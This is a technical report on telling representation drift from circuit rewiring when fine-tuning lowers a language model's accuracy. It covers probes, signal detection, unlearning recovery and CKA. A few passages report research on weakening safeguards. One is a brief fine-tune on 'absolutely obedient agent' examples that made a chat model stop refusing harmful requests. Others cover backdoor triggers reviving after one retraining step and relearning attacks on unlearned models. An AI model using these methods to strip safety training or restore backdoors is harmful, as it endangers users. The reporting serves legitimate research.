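# Separating representation drift from circuit rewiring when fine-tuning makes a model worse

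## What can change inside a model when fine-tuning lowers its accuracy

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that can already do something useful. Developers fine-tune a language model to add a skill, knowledge or a way of answering. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The model's earlier abilities depend on the same weights, so a model that improves at a new task may get worse at an old one. Researchers call this loss forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. Below, the base model is the model before fine-tuning, whatever training came earlier, and the fine-tuned model is the model afterward. The old task is the one the model got worse at, and the new task is the one it was fine-tuned to do.

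Forgetting in language models is often partial and uneven. Harmon (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counts the questions a model answers correctly before further training but wrongly afterwards, because gains on other questions can hide these losses in an average score. By this measure, continued pretraining on text from one domain causes moderate forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning applied to a base model causes low to moderate forgetting and moderate to large gains in mathematics and logic. Forgetting also varies between models given the same kind of training. In *CapTrack* (2026), which evaluates forgetting across many abilities, instruction fine-tuning lowered response coverage, one aspect of helpfulness, by 0.9% in Alibaba's Qwen models, 14.1% in Meta's Llama models and 18.5% in Google's Gemma models. Comprehension of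 a supplied context hardly changed in any of them.

Accuracy scores measure a loss at the model's output but don't identify its cause. One possible cause is representation drift, in which the fine-tuned model encodes the information needed for the old task differently or no longer encodes it at all. The other is circuit rewiring, in which the model still encodes that information in its old form but later computation uses it differently. The two can occur together.

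Accuracy alone can't identify which change occurred, even when it falls to zero. In *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026), a network's accuracy on its first task fell from 0.548 to exactly zero after training on later tasks. The researchers then froze the network and trained only a new final layer on the first task. Accuracy returned to 0.415, about 76% of the original, so the frozen network had kept most of what the first task required.

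### Layers, activations and features

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes an internal state, a list of numbers called activations, for every position in the prompt (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*). The state at one position can draw on the states at earlier positions but not later ones. The model generates its answer from the final layer's state at the last position.

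Each layer has two main kinds of component, attention heads and feed-forward blocks (also called MLPs). An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for each position it can draw on, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the state at the current position. A feed-forward block transforms the state at each position separately. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, attention mainly routes and combines information, while feed-forward blocks often transform it and retrieve stored facts.

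Neither kind of component overwrites the state. Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. If h(0) is the initial encoding of the tokens, and a(k) and m(k) are the outputs of the attention heads and the feed-forward block in layer k, then the state after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + a(2) + m(2) + … + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ).

The formula omits a rescaling step that most models apply between components, but only the additive structure matters here. A contribution from layer 3 remains in the total at layer 30 unless a later component cancels it.

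To interpret a state made up of thousands of numbers, researchers usually describe it in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input, such as text being in French or a picture showing something yellow. Researchers commonly use the working assumption that the network encodes each feature as a direction in the space of activations. The state is then a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. This assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, has a good deal of support but also known exceptions, since some features, such as the days of the week, seem to need more than one dimension.

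Individual neurons, meaning single entries in the list of activations, are a poor guide to features. One reason is that networks can encode more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this in small artificial networks and named it superposition. Another reason is that a neuron's response depends on how the features line up with the axes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the example of two features that each occupy one neuron. If both directions turn by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, yet the directions remain perpendicular and no information is lost. A neuron-by-neuron comparison of the two networks would show a large change. Whether that change harms the old task depends on the computation that follows.

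Each component in the model adds its output to a shared total, so it can influence any later component. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) follows the usual practice of treating the model as a graph, with attention heads and feed-forward blocks as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a sparse part of this graph that carries out a particular task. Circuit rewiring is a change in which components carry out the task or in what they read from one another. After fine-tuning, for instance, a different head may fetch the relevant word from the prompt, or the same head may fetch it from another position.

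### Representation and reader depend on where the boundary lies

To distinguish encoding information from using it, an investigator chooses a layer of the model as the boundary. The activations at that layer for a given input are the representation, and the reader is all the later computation that turns the representation into an answer. If h is the part of the model up to the boundary and g is the part after it, the base model computes g₀(h₀(x)) for an input x and the fine-tuned model computes g₁(h₁(x)). Representation drift is any difference between h₀(x) and h₁(x) on the same inputs. Rewiring above the boundary changes g. Accuracy scores compare the two models only as wholes and don't measure changes in h and g separately.

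In a language model, the cut has to run across all positions of the prompt. Laubrock points out that the last position can read the text directly in every layer, and indirectly through the positions in between. An investigator who records the state at a single position therefore misses some of the routes by which information reaches the answer, and might mistake a change in the representation at another position for a change in the reader.

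Research on image classifiers has often placed the boundary, by convention, just before the final layer, which turns the network's features into class scores. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, use this division to define shallow and deep forgetting. Shallow forgetting is the change in the network's own accuracy on an old task. Deep forgetting is the change in the accuracy of a probe, a simple classifier trained on the frozen features. The boundary is natural for a classifier with one output layer but arbitrary for a language model, which may have dozens of layers between where it has encoded a fact and where it produces a word.

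The choice of boundary matters because a rewired lower layer appears as drift at any higher boundary whose incoming state it affects. Suppose fine-tuning changes only one attention head, in layer 8 of a 32-layer model. If the boundary is at layer 4, the representation is the same in both models and the altered head belongs to the reader, so the diagnosis is rewiring. If the boundary is at layer 12, the term a(8) in the sum has changed, and later terms that depend on it may have changed too. The representation now differs while the reader's weights are the same, so the diagnosis is drift. Both diagnoses correctly describe the same change. The distinction is uninformative at the extremes, because a boundary at the input makes the whole model a reader and a boundary after the last layer makes nearly all of it representation.

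A diagnosis is therefore incomplete without a stated boundary, and the choice of boundary can change the answer in practice. In the experiment from *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, a new final layer trained on the penultimate representation recovered an accuracy of 0.468, or 85% of the original, compared with 76% from the full frozen network. In *Learning continually with representational drift*, van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that each level of processing in the brain inherits the changes of earlier levels and adds its own, although the pattern they report across brain regions is not strictly hierarchical. In an artificial network, later layers inherit changes because they take their input from earlier ones. This helps an investigator locate the change, since if a representation is unchanged at layer 4 and altered at layer 12, the first relevant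 change lies somewhere between them.

Representation drift can also change a circuit. An attention head computes its attention weights from the states it receives, so a head above the boundary may begin to attend to different positions even though fine-tuning never changed its parameters. An investigator who maps the circuit will then report rewiring, although drift in lower layers caused it. Evidence that the circuit changed is therefore not by itself evidence that the head's parameters changed.

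Changes on the two sides of the boundary can also depend on each other. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) replaced a base model's late layers with those of its fine-tuned version, and compared the effect of this replacement when the earlier state came from the base model and when it came from the fine-tuned model. The effect was larger with the fine-tuned model's earlier state in all five pairs of released models, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters. An effect that appears only when two changes occur together is an interaction, and it cannot be attributed wholly to either one. Zhou studied behaviour acquired through training, so the result does not establish that interactions of the same size occur in forgetting, but it does make it risky to assume that a loss of accuracy will split neatly into shares for drift and rewiring.

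### Drift with and without a loss of performance

Neuroscientists use "representational drift" to describe how the neurons that respond to a familiar place or smell gradually change over days and weeks while the animal's behaviour stays the same. Van der Veldt and colleagues propose using the term in the same way for artificial networks. They define drift as a lasting change in the representation of a task without a change in performance on that task. If performance also changes, they call it learning or forgetting.

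In this report, "representation drift" covers changes in a representation whether or not they contribute to the loss of accuracy. Someone investigating the loss finds a changed representation first and learns later, if at all, whether the change contributed. A definition limited to changes that contribute could not be applied until then.

Drift in the narrow sense does occur, and it matters for diagnosis. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, trained an image classifier on a sequence of tasks and tracked how it encoded a fixed set of pictures from the first task. With plain sequential training, the network rapidly lost the earlier tasks. With replay, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into the new training, it retained them. Its representation of the first task still changed with every further task, faster in the later layers than in the early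 ones. The same held for a recurrent network that learned 18 cognitive tasks one after another. With replay, nearly all its accuracies, on every task at every stage, were at least 0.95, but the correlation between its earliest and latest patterns of activity over a trial fell to 0.59.

A network can thus retain a task very well despite large drift. This is probably because replay trains the whole network on the old examples, so the reader can adjust as the representation moves. When Si and Qin added a penalty that held the first task's representation in place during replay, accuracy on that task did not improve, and the network learned new tasks less well. They note that the penalty may restrict learning for other reasons, and their networks are small compared with language models. Still, drift in a model that has forgotten something is only a candidate cause, and its size is hard to interpret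 without knowing how the reader uses the changed representation.

### The feature-reader model

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, offer a model simple enough to follow this relation exactly. An input consists of n feature values f = (f₁, …, fₙ), none of them negative. The model encodes feature i as a vector φᵢ in a space of m dimensions. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix Φ, the representation is Φf. A reader w, also a vector with m entries, turns the representation into an output:

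output = w·Φf = (w·φ₁)f₁ + (w·φ₂)f₂ + … + (w·φₙ)fₙ.

The quantity w·φᵢ measures how strongly the output depends on feature i. Masip and colleagues call w a probe, but "reader" is the better word because in this model w is the part of the network that reads the features. The boundary lies between Φ and w. The model assumes that the features are known in advance, which they never are in a real network.

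Whether a reader can do its job depends partly on how crowded the representation is. Masip and colleagues measure crowding by a feature's allocated capacity,

Cᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ·φⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all features including i itself. If φᵢ is at right angles to every other feature vector, all the other terms vanish and Cᵢ is 1. Overlap makes the denominator larger and the capacity smaller, and a feature whose vector has shrunk to zero has capacity zero by definition. The measure goes back to the work on superposition. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, interpret it as the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself, and the capacities of all features together cannot exceed the number of dimensions.

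Further training can rotate a feature vector or change its length, and from these two movements Masip and colleagues derive three kinds of damage:

- Overlap: a feature rotates towards another one, and both lose capacity.
- Fading: a feature's vector becomes shorter. If it overlaps with others it also loses capacity, because the others now drown it out. A feature can suffer the same fate when its neighbours grow.
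- Readout misalignment: the feature keeps its capacity but has turned or changed its length, while the reader has stayed as it was. The reader then extracts a weaker, stronger or mixed signal.

In the main version of the model, each task has its own reader, and training on the new task does not change the old task's reader. All forgetting in this version is therefore what this report calls drift, and misalignment arises because the representation moves while the reader stays fixed. This version does not cover the case where the reader changes while the representation stays fixed. Masip and colleagues come closer to that case in an appendix on readers shared by all tasks, but even there they derive only how the features move.

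The model yields a prediction about which new tasks do most harm. Training on a new task B with reader w_B and step size η moves each feature vector, on average, by

Δφᵢ = −η (Σⱼ γⱼ Sᵢⱼ − βᵢ) w_B,

where γⱼ = w_B·φⱼ is the new reader's dependence on feature j, Sᵢⱼ is the average of fᵢfⱼ over the new data and measures how much the two features occur together, and βᵢ is the average product of feature i with the correct answer, so that it measures how well the feature predicts the new task. If a feature never occurs in the new data, every term in the bracket is zero and the feature stays where it is. A new task with entirely different features is thus the harmless case, at least without weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all weights a little at every step and so fades unused features as well. The dangerous tasks are those in which the old features keep occurring but mean something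 else, or nothing. The bracket is then large, and nothing in the new task rewards the network for keeping those features apart.

Simulations with 80 features in 20 dimensions supported this. When the old and new tasks shared no features, forgetting was close to zero. When they shared all their features, the network lost an average of 21% of its old-task performance if the features had the same meaning in both tasks, 33% if they had opposite meanings, and slightly more, 36%, if the old features were irrelevant to the new task. Forgetting increased with the number of readers per task and the number of encoder layers, and in the deeper networks tasks interfered even when they shared no features.

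The simulations also show that the network's output can overstate forgetting. In the case with identical meanings, where the network lost 0.21, a newly fitted reader lost almost nothing. The features had grown longer during the new training, so the old reader, calibrated to the shorter vectors, overshot. When the tasks shared half their features, and those shared features were irrelevant to the new task, the network lost 0.26 and a newly fitted reader lost 0.12, so roughly half of the apparent forgetting was misalignment.

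Masip and colleagues then applied their measures to a real network, a six-layer vision transformer that learned to classify pictures in five successive tasks. They estimated its features with a crosscoder, which fits one set of features to several versions of a model. As the network learned new tasks, the important features lost capacity in the last layer but gained it in the two earlier layers examined. The network's representation therefore appears to be decaying only if the boundary is placed at the top. They call the result preliminary because the network is small and the features are estimates.

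### A worked example in two dimensions

An example with two features and two dimensions shows what such measurements can and cannot separate. Let the first feature be φ₁ = (1, 0), the second φ₂ = (0, 1), and the reader w = (1, 0). The output is then f₁, the value of the first feature. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), and the old task is to classify an input as "yes" when the first feature is present. The model classifies an input as "yes" whenever its output exceeds 0.4, which gives the right answer on all four possible inputs.

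In case A, fine-tuning rotates both features by 60 degrees and leaves the reader unchanged. The features are now (0.5, 0.866) and (−0.866, 0.5), and the output is 0.5f₁ − 0.866f₂. In case B, the features stay in place and the reader rotates by minus 60 degrees, to (0.5, −0.866), which gives the same output. Both models are now wrong when the two features are present together, because the output is then −0.366. They are still right on the other three inputs, so their accuracy drops from 100% to 75%.

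Case A is pure drift and case B is a pure change of the reader. They give the same output for every input, including inputs with feature values other than 0 and 1, so no behavioural test can tell them apart. The difference is visible only inside the model, where an input with the first feature alone produces the activation (1, 0) in case B and (0.5, 0.866) in case A. This comparison assumes that the axes mean the same thing before and after fine-tuning, which is not always a safe assumption. Fitting a new reader restores perfect accuracy in both cases, which shows that the information is still there but not what caused the loss of accuracy. If the reader in case A had rotated along with the features, the output would have remained f₁ throughout, and the result would have been drift in the neuroscientists' sense.

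In case C, fine-tuning moves the first feature onto the second, so that both are (0, 1). An input with only the first feature and an input with only the second now produce the same activation. The information that distinguished them is lost, so no reader above the boundary, however complicated, can give them different answers. If all four inputs are equally common, the best possible reader is right on three of them.

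Much of what fine-tuning does probably lies between these cases. Suppose that only the first feature moves, to (0.5, 0.866), while the second stays at (0, 1). The angle between them shrinks from 90 to 30 degrees, and the capacity of each falls to 1/(1 + 0.75), or 0.57. The old reader now gives 0.5f₁, which still exceeds the threshold when it should, but by 0.1 instead of 0.6. A new reader (2, 0) recovers f₁ exactly, but it is twice as long as the old one, so it also doubles any noise in the activations.

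| Case | First feature | Second feature | Reader | Output | Capacity of first feature | Best that a new reader can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | f₁ | 1 | exact |
| A | (0.5, 0.866) | (−0.866, 0.5) | (1, 0) | 0.5f₁ − 0.866f₂ | 1 | exact |
| B | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, −0.866) | 0.5f₁ − 0.866f₂ | 1 | exact |
| Intermediate | (0.5, 0.866) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.5f₁ | 0.57 | exact, with noise doubled |
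| C | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | cannot separate the features |

A linear reader can isolate a feature exactly if the feature's vector is not a combination of the others, as in the intermediate case. Masip and colleagues write that a perfect linear readout requires the vector to be orthogonal to all the others, but this applies to a reader that points in the feature's own direction, which Shi and colleagues call tied. In the intermediate case, the tied reader (0.5, 0.866) returns f₁ + 0.866f₂, so it picks up most of the second feature along with the first. Shi and colleagues show that an untied reader, which can point in other directions, can do better on the same representation. In a layer with many more features than dimensions, most vectors are combinations of the others and a linear reader cannot avoid some interference, so the orthogonality requirement is closer to the truth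 for large models than for this example. However, the later layers of a language model are not linear, and Shi and colleagues give cases in which a nonlinear reader recovers features that no linear reader can.

The last two rows of the table also show that capacity is a weak indicator of what a reader can still recover. For two features of equal length at an angle θ, the capacity is 1/(1 + cos²θ), and a reader that isolates one of them multiplies the noise by 1/sin θ. Reducing the angle from 30 to 10 degrees lowers the capacity only from 0.57 to 0.51 but raises the noise factor from 2 to almost 6. At zero degrees the capacity is still 0.5, but a reader can no longer separate the two features. In simulations by Masip and colleagues where old and new tasks gave the same features opposite meanings, the capacity of the old features rose, yet a newly fitted reader lost 0.16 of its performance.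 They attribute this to features moving relative to one another, which a measure taken feature by feature does not detect.

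## Checking that an ability was lost and not only the answer

Accuracy can fall for superficial reasons even when the model still has the ability. The fine-tuned model may answer in a format that the scoring program does not recognise, fail on one wording of a question but not on others, or favour one answer while still telling the cases apart. An investigator can check for all of these in the model's outputs, which takes far less work than analysing its internal states.

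### Checks on the outputs

Both models should receive the same prompts, including any system message and worked examples, and be scored by the same rule. The investigator then repeats the test with several wordings. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a different prompt restored abilities that a model seemed to have lost. If the loss appears with only some wordings, the model still has the ability, and the investigator needs to explain why the model no longer uses it with those wordings.

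The total probability the model places on the permitted answers also matters. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems at a high learning rate, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell from 84% to 9%. Guessing would get about half of such questions right. So either the fine-tuned model mostly gave no answer that the program could count, or it was reliably wrong, which is only possible if it could still distinguish the "yes" questions from the "no" questions. Comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly, and ignoring every other continuation, would show which. The sum of the two probabilities is worth reporting separately because fine-tuning can also raise it. When Palit and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on documents stating new facts,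 its recall of old facts at first rose slightly, although the training data contained none of them, because the training had made the model favour answers over other continuations.

Accuracy changes only when the model's preferred answer changes, so an evaluation should also report a graded score, such as the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the best wrong one. If that gap falls from 3 to 0.1 on every question, accuracy stays at 100%. If it then falls to -0.1, accuracy drops to zero. Judged by accuracy alone, the model seems to lose the whole ability in the second step, even though most of the decline happened in the first.

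Finally, the size of the drop varies when the same fine-tuning is repeated with different random seeds. Zheng and colleagues ran each of their experiments on released models three times. After a sequence of eight tasks, the average score was 47.4 with ordinary fine-tuning (spread 0.4) and 48.8 with one modified procedure (spread 1.2), so a single run of each could have ranked them in the opposite order.

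### Threshold and sensitivity

Suppose a model judges whether two texts have the same author. Its score for a pair is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", and it answers "yes" when the score is above zero. Accuracy depends on how well the scores separate same-author pairs from different-author pairs, and on where zero falls among the scores. Signal detection theory measures these two factors separately.

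Separation is measured by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" pair has a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" pair. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, and adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged. Sensitivity is

d′ = √2 · z(AUC),

where z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. If the scores of both kinds of pair follow normal curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion describes the position of the threshold:

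c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where H is the share of "yes" pairs that the model answers with "yes", and F is the share of "no" pairs that it answers with "yes". A criterion of zero means no bias, and a positive one means that the model is reluctant to answer "yes".

In a constructed example, the base model's scores average 1 for "yes" pairs and −1 for "no" pairs, each with a standard deviation of 1. The two kinds of pair are equally common. Fine-tuning might lower every score by 2, or it might move the averages to 0.2 and −0.2.

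| Model | H | F | Accuracy | AUC | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 84% | 16% | 84% | 0.92 | 2.0 | 0 |
| All scores lowered by 2 | 16% | 0.1% | 58% | 0.92 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Averages moved together | 58% | 42% | 58% | 0.61 | 0.4 | 0 |

Both fine-tuned models are 58% accurate. In the first, moving the threshold from 0 to −2 restores the original 84% accuracy, so the model can still do the task. In the second, no threshold gives higher accuracy than the current one.

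Unlike the AUC, the formula for d′ assumes curves of equal width. The investigator should compute both measures separately for each type of question. If fine-tuning raises the scores for one type and lowers them for another, the pooled AUC falls even though the order within each type is intact.

Palit and colleagues found an effect like the threshold shift in the recall of facts, where there are many possible answers. They trained a small transformer on invented biographies of two groups of people, A and B. Group A's home towns, employers and other attributes came from one half of the possible answers, and group B's came from the other. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It then partly recovered, although group A never reappeared in training, and afterwards declined slowly.

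To explain the collapse, they split the change in the scores of each old fact a, after t steps of fine-tuning, into two parts:

change in scores = m(t) + vₐ(t),

where m(t) is the average change over all of A's facts about the same attribute, and vₐ(t) is what remains for the individual fact. Subtracting m(t) from the scores removed the collapse entirely and left only the slow decline. The new training had pushed the internal states of all old facts in the same direction, towards the half that contained the new answers. The individual facts kept their positions relative to one another at first and lost them gradually.

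This common shift was already present in the state that entered the model's final readout. If the boundary between representation and readout is drawn there, the shift counts as representation drift, so a shifted threshold is not evidence that the representation stayed the same.

A similar collapse occurred in OLMo 2 1B, a released language model. Removing the strongest direction from each weight update restored recall of most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. When the new facts were about real products, whose names hint at their manufacturers, recall of the old facts never recovered during training, but the same edit restored most of it. So even a lasting loss of recall can be a loss of access to facts the model still stores. The evidence from released models is limited to this one, and the researchers chose answers for the new facts that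 were not answers to any of the old facts they tracked.

### When the output contains no trace of the ability

An unchanged d′ is good evidence that an ability has survived, but a d′ of zero is weak evidence that it is gone. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proves the extreme case for unlearning, the deliberate removal of particular data from a trained model. Deleting a classifier's output unit for one class reduces its accuracy on that class to zero, because the network can no longer choose it. The hidden layers all come before the output unit, so their activations stay the same, as do the results of any probe trained on them.

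The deleted unit is a special case of a general result. For any network g, one can build a second network that also has all the original model's features in its last hidden layer, connected to the output by weights of zero. The second network gives the same outputs as g on every input, and a linear probe on its last hidden layer recovers at least as much as it could from the original model. Any score computed from outputs alone, such as accuracy, AUC or the distance to another model's outputs, is therefore the same for g and the second network.

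Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 methods for making small image classifiers forget the digit 3 or the corresponding class in a set of clothing pictures. Almost all the methods reduced accuracy on the class to 0.6% or less, but probe results differed greatly between methods. The researchers compared these results with those from networks trained from the start without the class, because even in those networks a probe can partly identify the class by its resemblance to other classes. They tested no language models, but the argument about the deleted unit does not depend on the kind of network.

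### Spurious forgetting

Zheng and colleagues use "spurious forgetting" to mean a loss of performance without a loss of the underlying knowledge. In one of their examples, on safety training, Llama-2-7B-Chat at first refused every harmful request in a standard test. They fine-tuned it on ten harmless examples that taught it to present itself as an "absolutely obedient agent". After ten training steps, it failed to refuse 99.8% of the harmful requests. They then trained it for ten epochs on ten of the original model's refusals of requests from outside the test, after which it failed to refuse only 0.8%.

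In another experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on eight tasks in turn. The first two were judging the stance of Chinese social media posts and classifying the tone of statements on monetary policy. After the fifth task, a set of school science questions, the model's scores on both were exactly zero. After the sixth, which was arithmetic, they returned to 42% and 62% without any retraining on the old tasks. But the score on the science questions fell from 59% to 25% during the arithmetic training and was still 24% after the eighth task.

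The best evidence comes from a controlled experiment by Zheng and colleagues. They trained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then taught it to answer questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of the start of this last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To test whether the facts were still there, they retrained copies of the model for one epoch on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was nearly 100% for copies taken during the first 150 steps and still 96% for copies taken at the end of the last stage. Half of the old data is a lot of retraining, but the attributes were assigned at random, so the questions in one half contained almost no information about the answers in the other.

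They conclude that fine-tuning had undone the model's "task alignment", meaning its ability to apply its knowledge to a particular task. The first 150 steps changed the weights along much the same directions as the original question-answering training had, which suggests that they were reversing it. Later steps changed the lower layers in nearly perpendicular directions. The resulting shifts in the internal states seemed to begin in the lower layers and spread upwards. If the boundary were set above those layers, these shifts would count as drift. But task alignment is defined by behaviour, so a change in the reader could also undo it. Other research has traced forgetting to the output embeddings, at the opposite end of the model.

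Their remedy, Freeze, holds the input embeddings and the lowest layers fixed during fine-tuning.

| Experiment | Ordinary fine-tuning | With Freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Old biography questions answered correctly | 11% | 44% (7 layers, stopped early) |
| Harmful requests not refused (lower is better) | 99.8% | 79.6% (3 layers), 1.2% (6 layers) |
| Average score after eight tasks | 47.4 | 53.2 (3 layers), 51.9 (6 layers) |
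| Edited facts retained after ten rounds | 62.5% | 70.9% (1 layer, from the second round), 53.8% (3 layers throughout) |

On the biographies, no method other than Freeze exceeded 23% without stored old data while keeping accuracy on the new task above 99%. But mixing in 20% of the old data gave 77%, so Freeze prevented well under half of the loss. Freeze also made the results worse in the last experiment when it covered too many layers, probably because the model then had too little freedom to learn. The safety result is hard to interpret for a related reason. The new behaviour there is the loss of the old one, so freezing six layers may simply have kept ten training steps from having much effect.

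### The wrapper hypothesis

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) argued in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over an ability and leaves the ability itself intact. In their main experiment, they took a small transformer that had learned to count how often the letter *a* occurs in a string and fine-tuned it to count *b* instead. In some of the fine-tuning data, *b* always occurred exactly once more than *a*, so the model could succeed by counting *a* and adding one.

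Accuracy at counting a's collapsed quickly under these conditions. Jain and colleagues then searched for the neurons whose removal would most improve the old task. When fine-tuning had used a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 of these neurons restored the old ability, and performance on the new task fell correspondingly. A linear probe could still recover the number of a's from the fine-tuned model's internal states. With a higher learning rate, the probe did worse in some cases, so the wrapper doesn't fully explain the results even on these simple tasks. Where the researchers could locate the wrapper, it was often in the later half of the model, so it counts as a change in the reader if the boundary is near the middle.

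### What quick recovery shows

When a little retraining restores an ability, much of what the ability requires has probably survived. But recovery doesn't identify what had hidden the ability. The ability came back quickly both in Palit and colleagues' experiment with biographies, where a shared shift in the representation had hidden it, and in the counting experiment, where the cause was a few neurons, often late in the model.

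Retraining may also teach the task from scratch. Refusing requests is easy to learn, and a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the safety test that Zheng and colleagues used. They do not report how training on the same ten refusals affects a model that never had safety training. The necessary control is a model that never had the ability, trained on the same examples with the same settings and compared with the fine-tuned model at each step. Only the fine-tuned model's advantage over this control is evidence that the ability survived.

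Jain and colleagues fine-tuned small language models to stop writing stories with a plot twist, then retrained them to write twists and compared them with a control model that had never seen twists. In one version, 12% of the stories from both the fine-tuned model and the control had a twist at the start of retraining. After 30 steps, the share was 56% for the fine-tuned model and 31% for the control. After 3,000 steps, it was 75% and 81%. The fine-tuned model's advantage was visible only early on, so its result after 3,000 steps alone would not show how much of the ability had survived.

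Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a sharper contrast in image classifiers with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the network give a label the attacker chose. Editing the last layer made three kinds of trigger largely ineffective. One training step on 120 clean and 8 poisoned pictures brought the attack's success rate back to 76–100%, but the same step left it at 1–2% in a network that had never had the trigger.

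Unlearning research uses the same retraining test on language models whose knowledge was removed on purpose. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), a score that unlearning had reduced from 78.9 to zero returned to 78.2 after retraining. Such a score can greatly overstate the breadth of recovery. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), a model retrained for 1,000 steps on two of five forgotten topics answered only 9 of 60 questions on the other three. The test questions should therefore be ones that the retraining left out. If the facts are unrelated, correct answers to these questions are mostly evidence of recovery rather than new learning, since learning one fact does not teach another. Testing a skill still requires a separate control, because a newly learned skill also carries over to new questions.

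*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) relies on held-out accuracy after retraining because the size of a rebound is hard to interpret when models start from different accuracies. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), one model's score on the targeted knowledge rose after retraining, but its general accuracy also rose, from 26% to 55%. The retraining had partly repaired a model that was broken in every respect, rather than specifically restoring the targeted knowledge, so investigators should also track unrelated abilities.

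A failure to recover is not conclusive either, because it may reflect the training settings. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) applied the same retraining to several unlearned models and to a control that had never been trained on the data. With one common optimiser, no model showed any recovery, and with another, all of them lost their general usefulness. The test was informative only in a middle range of learning rates.

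## Measuring whether the representation moved and can still be read

To find out why an ability no longer shows in the output, an investigator can run the same old-task inputs through the base and fine-tuned models and record both models' activations at the boundary. Linear CKA between the two sets of activations measures whether the overall arrangement of the inputs has changed. A probe retrained on the fine-tuned model's activations tests whether they still contain the task information. Applying the base model's probe to them without retraining tests whether that information is still in the same place in activation space.

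### Linear CKA

Let X hold the base model's activations and Y the fine-tuned model's, with one row per input and one column per neuron, after subtracting each column's average. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, define linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA, as

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The formula is easier to understand through pairs of inputs. The dot products between all pairs form a table of similarities for each model, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables. It is 1 when they are proportional to each other.

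Rotating the activations together doesn't change the dot products between them, so CKA(X, XR) = 1 for any rotation R, as *POUR* (2025) proves in a study of unlearning. This is useful for comparing networks trained from different starting points, which often learn similar arrangements in different orientations. It is a weakness when diagnosing forgetting, because whatever reads the representation may not have rotated with it. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) points out that shuffling the pixels of every picture in the same way also leaves CKA unchanged, although it destroys the pictures' spatial structure.

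The two-dimensional example from earlier shows that CKA may have little to do with accuracy. If the four inputs are equally common, CKA is 1 in case A, where rotating both features cut accuracy to 75%. It is 0.76 in the intermediate case, where accuracy stayed at 100%, and 0.71 in case C, where the information is gone.

CKA also gives most weight to the directions along which the activations vary most. Suppose a representation consists of two independent features, one with 100 times the variance of the other. Erasing the smaller feature still leaves a CKA of 0.99995 with the original representation, even if the old task depended on that feature and the model can no longer do it.

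A further problem arises with few inputs and many neurons, where CKA comes out too high. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for unrelated random data. For n inputs and two layers of the same width p, it simplifies to

CKA ≈ p / (p + n + 1).

With 4,096 neurons, a common width for a model of 8 billion parameters, random data would score 0.98 on 100 inputs, 0.80 on 1,000 and 0.29 on 10,000. Real activations vary mostly along fewer than 4,096 directions, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it always biases the result towards the conclusion that the representation has hardly changed.

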